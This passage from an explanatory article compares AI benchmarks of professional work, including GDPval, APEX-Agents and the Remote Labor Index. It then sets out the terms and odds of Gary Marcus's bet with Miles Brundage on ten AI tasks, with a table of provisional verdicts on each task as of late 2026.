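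The kind of work matters more. GDPval mostly requires text and spreadsheets, which models handle well, while the freelance projects require video, music and 3D design. How much the worker has to find out also matters. GDPval supplies only the relevant files, while APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, mixes them with unrelated documents, as a real office might. Opus 4.6 led APEX-Agents with only 30%, although the tasks take an expert just two hours. Different graders and tools probably explain some of the gap in scores between the tests.

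How long a task takes a person is a good guide to how hard it is for AI in programming, but a poor one elsewhere. On the Remote Labor Index, models succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones. They couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, yet they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. A 12-hour horizon in software is therefore poor evidence about 12-hour jobs in general.

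All these tests also omit the part of Ng's design that most resembles employment, since the AI gets one set of instructions and no client answers its questions or teaches it the job. Brand and Burnham conclude that even top scores on the three tests of professional work would mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, not that AI could take over whole professions. The study of open-ended AI research by Kirgis and colleagues came closer to Ng's test in length and secrecy, but it included no training or human comparison.

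### Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, Marcus bet Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten specific tasks by the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000).

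A panel acceptable to both will decide. Ten separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task within reasonable limits, and the two suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The panel can also count a task that is clearly feasible even if nobody has done it. The verdicts below are provisional, and several depend on how strictly the panel reads the terms.

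| Task | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes, plot twists and characters' motives | Uncertain, since models still misread pictures |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met; GPT-5 already had full marks for reading |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing anything | Plausible, if the system checks each fact against a source |
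| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Partly met; the best models master the small games of ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Plausible, because software can look up every case |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Not established; the length is feasible, but "bug-free" is a severe standard |
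| Write Pulitzer-quality books, fiction and non-fiction, almost unaided | Doubtful |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays almost unaided | Doubtful |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-quality scientific discoveries almost unaided | Arguable, if the panel accepts mathematics such as the Navier–Stokes result |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met, given the scale of recent proofs in Lean |

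The proof task became easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The system now has to translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which build on results already in formal libraries, and get all 20 right. The other nine tasks don't specify a number, so the panel will have to decide how many good briefs or obituaries are enough. The results of Humanity's First Exam show why one lucky success shouldn't count as an ability.

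Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win the bet. If those are the books and the screenplays, AI must complete all the others, including writing bug-free code and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Marcus is therefore still more likely to win, though AI's progress in games and mathematics has made that less certain than it was in January 2025, when forecasters gave him an 83% chance, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

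Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. It would show breadth, but only the video-game task requires learning something new through practice. An AI could therefore win Brundage the bet and still fail to learn a week's work in a call centre. The bet is also a strange measure of human-level ability, because Marcus and Brundage themselves classify only the first four tasks as ones an ordinary adult could be expected to do.
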